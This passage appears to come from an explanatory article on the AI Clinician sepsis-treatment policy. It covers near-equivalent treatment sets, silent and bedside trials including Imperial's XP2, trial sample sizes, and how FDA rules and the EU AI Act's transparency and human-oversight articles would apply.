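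$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\}$$

Here *V\** is the best achievable value in that state, ζ is the margin, and *Q* with the superscript π is the worst-case value. If the method works as intended, a doctor can choose freely from every list and lose no more than 5% in total. The margin is a percentage because a fixed loss of five points could be minor for a patient with a 95% chance of survival but serious for one with a 20% chance.

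Their proof covers only problems in which a patient never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Sepsis patients do return to earlier clusters, and many studies assign a negative reward for death. The team tested the method on artificial problems in which states can recur. They also applied it to sepsis data with 750 clusters and 25 treatments, and found near-equivalent treatments that they considered clinically meaningful.

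This design partly solves the problem of doctors who follow only half of a recommendation. The policy's value already accounts for the doctor's choice, as long as that choice is on the list. However, the guarantee applies to estimated values, so if the records make fluid look better than it is, the list will be biased towards fluid.

### From silent trials to the bedside

Analysis of past records can't show how a system will work on a ward, so Zhao recommends silent trials, then limited use, then a controlled trial. In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data, but the doctors in charge don't see its advice. The hospital can learn how often measurements are missing or late, how many recommendations lack support, and how often the software suggests one of the named hazards. Because nobody follows the advice, a silent trial can't show whether it would help.

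*AI Clinician XP2*, a trial-registry entry from Imperial College London, describes an earlier study, XP1, in which off-duty intensive-care doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice on batches of de-identified patient data. The researchers wanted to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety for current British patients. The entry gives no results from XP1.

In XP2, experienced intensive-care doctors would use the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The registry lists the study as not yet enrolling, with 64 planned participants and no results, though such entries can be out of date.

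The plan excludes patients who are not to receive full treatment, such as those for whom doctors have ruled out vasopressors. This avoids using the system on the patients whose records are most misleading. A hospital using the AI Clinician afterwards would therefore need a reliable way to keep it switched off for these patients.

Imperial College London presents XP2 as a test of feasibility before a large randomised trial. It cannot test much more than that, because it has no comparison group receiving ordinary care and is far smaller than a trial of mortality would have to be. Such a trial would need about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 30%. For a fall from 25% to 22%, which might be more realistic, it would need more than 3,000 in each group.

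A small bedside study can still answer questions that the records can't. Zhao suggests recording how the system presents its advice, how quickly doctors respond and when they override it, because the later trial will test the policy as modified by doctors. Monitoring has to continue after adoption because doctors may change their habits in response to the system, and the patients may change too.

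### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language.

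The AI Clinician's table could meet much of this demand. The software could show how many patients in the row received the recommended treatment, how many of them survived, and how this patient differs from the row's average. A doctor could then reject advice based on only six cases, for example. Neither a good general description of a network's training nor a list of influential measurements would let a doctor check why the network preferred one dose for one patient. The list leaves out the evidence behind the Q-values.

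For sepsis, the difference may not matter legally. The FDA's guidance does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, when a clinician has little time to review a recommendation. A sepsis policy would therefore probably count as a device however simple it was, and its maker would need evidence that it is safe and effective.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. This would normally include software that recommends sepsis treatment. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires effective human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance and override its output. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical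 devices.

Neither article requires that a person be able to read the whole model, so a neural network is not ruled out. Its maker would have to give doctors other means of interpreting the advice, such as a warning when few similar patients had received the recommended dose. A table does not automatically comply, because 48 averages per row may not help a doctor interpret the advice.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role. It covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage but not treatment recommendations in general. A patient whose vasopressor dose followed the AI Clinician's recommendation would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under this article.
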